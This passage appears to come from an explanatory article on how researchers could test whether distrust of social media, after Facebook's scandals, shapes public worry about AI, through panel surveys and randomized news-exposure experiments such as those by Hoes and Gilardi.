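Researchers could survey the same people repeatedly to see whether those who lost trust in social media then became more worried about AI. They could also randomly assign half the participants in an experiment to read about Facebook's scandals before answering questions about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments suggest that news stories can change such answers, at least briefly. The Facebook experiment could show whether the comparison with social media affects people's opinions of AI today, but not what they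 would have thought in 2018 without the techlash.
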